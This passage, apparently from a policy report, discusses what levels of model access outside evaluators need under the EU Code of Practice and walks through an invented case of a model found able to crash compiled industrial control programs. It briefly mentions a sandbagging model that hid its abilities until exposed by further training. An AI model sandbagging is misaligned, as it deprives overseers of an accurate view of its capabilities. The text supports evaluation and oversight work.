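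### What evaluators can do with different kinds of access

The Code requires providers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't spell out what that means. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels. They believe these correspond to the Code's terms "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative processes". The last column applies the levels to a search:

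| Level | What the evaluator gets | What a search can do |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | The model's answers and minimal information | Run a suite, reword requests and repeat attempts |
| AL2 | Some of the model's internals, such as token probabilities or activations, and substantial information | Also give credit for near misses, and look for concepts the suite never activates |
| AL3 | Full internals, permission to train the model, and comprehensive information | Also train on a few examples to bring out an ability |

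AL1 can include a helpful-only model, which answers without the usual refusals. AL3 matters most for a model that may be sandbagging, because further training exposed a sandbagging model that the blue team had missed in the auditing game.

Outsiders without access before release have to test the commercial product. Its filters can hide abilities, and request limits may prevent reliable statistics. An ACD-style search with thousands of generations would probably reach those limits quickly.

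Lack of time can limit an evaluation as much as lack of access. Apollo Research, an AI testing organisation, and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a search produces a promising lead on the fourth day, evaluators have hardly any time left to write new tasks, repair them and test the model again. Charnock and colleagues put evaluations of more than 20 business days at the long end of the range. Providers can save evaluators some time by sharing their own test results, so that evaluators can skip well-tested areas, and details of the training data, which help to rule out contamination.

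Providers have reasons to limit access. Token probabilities can reveal a model's size and structure, and leaked details of how to get past the model's safeguards would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues think providers can manage these risks while giving evaluators deeper access, by using a controlled interface instead of handing over the model. They suggest AL1 for a minor update, AL2 for a significant jump in ability, and AL3 for exceptional cases, such as when the release decision depends on the result.

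### An unexpected ability before release

Suppose a provider runs a generated search on a new model six weeks before its planned release in Europe. One task family contains compiled programs of the kind that control factory machines. The model sees only the machine code and has to find an input that makes the program crash. It succeeds in four of five attempts, and nobody at the company knew it could do this. (The case and its figures are invented.)

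**The retest inside the company.** The people who ran the search hand the finding to a separate team, which writes 60 new programs with planted flaws and runs the model on an isolated computer. A crash is easy to detect, so no judge model is necessary. The results are:

| Model | Programs crashed |
|---|---|
| New model without refusals | 38 of 60 (63%) |
| New model with its normal safeguards | 12 of 60 (20%) |
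| The company's previous model, without refusals | 3 of 60 (5%) |

The ability is real and new, though weaker than the result of four out of five suggested. The safeguards stop most attempts, but someone who could try ten times, with an independent 20% chance of success each time, would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

The provider then asks a government centre, such as CAISI, to test the model. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, and that developers often supply versions with fewer or no safeguards. (FedScoop reports that the centre has since changed its name to CAISSI.) Because the release depends on the result, the evaluators get AL3 access and four weeks. The provider tells them what the ability is and which prompts worked, but the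 evaluators write their own programs so that a mistake in the company's tasks can't affect both results. The model crashes 27 of their 50 programs, or 54%.

The provider concludes that the risk is unacceptable with the current safeguards, so it postpones the release, strengthens the safeguards and repeats both tests. It also considers offering the full ability only to selected security companies, which could use it to find and repair flaws.

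The finding doesn't affect the model's legal class, because the model already counts as a systemic risk for having taken more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Even if the model were smaller, the finding wouldn't raise its score under the Joint Research Centre's proposed formula, since none of the formula's benchmarks involves compiled programs.

As soon as the first retest confirms a hidden ability, the company tells its security staff and the people responsible for the release. If the model has found a flaw in a real product, the manufacturer gets the details at once. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives a full report before the release, as the Code requires. The report covers both retests, the elicitation methods, the new safeguards and the reasons for accepting the remaining risk.

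Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Real AI Leverage* suggests that such reports should include a standard summary of the model version, the evaluators' access, the elicitation methods, the statistical tests and the hazards covered. A regulator in another country could then decide whether to rely on the evaluation or repeat it. The public summary for this model could state that the model can find flaws in some compiled programs, and list the number of tasks, both teams' success rates and the restrictions on the model's use.

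The company and the centre keep the test programs, successful prompts, transcripts and ways around the old safeguards confidential, but the AI Office can see them on request. This secrecy may not last long, because the Code also gives independent evaluators free access to the model once it is released. If one of them finds the same ability and reports it responsibly, the provider's disclosure policy must allow publication within 30 business days, unless a heightened systemic risk justifies a longer delay.
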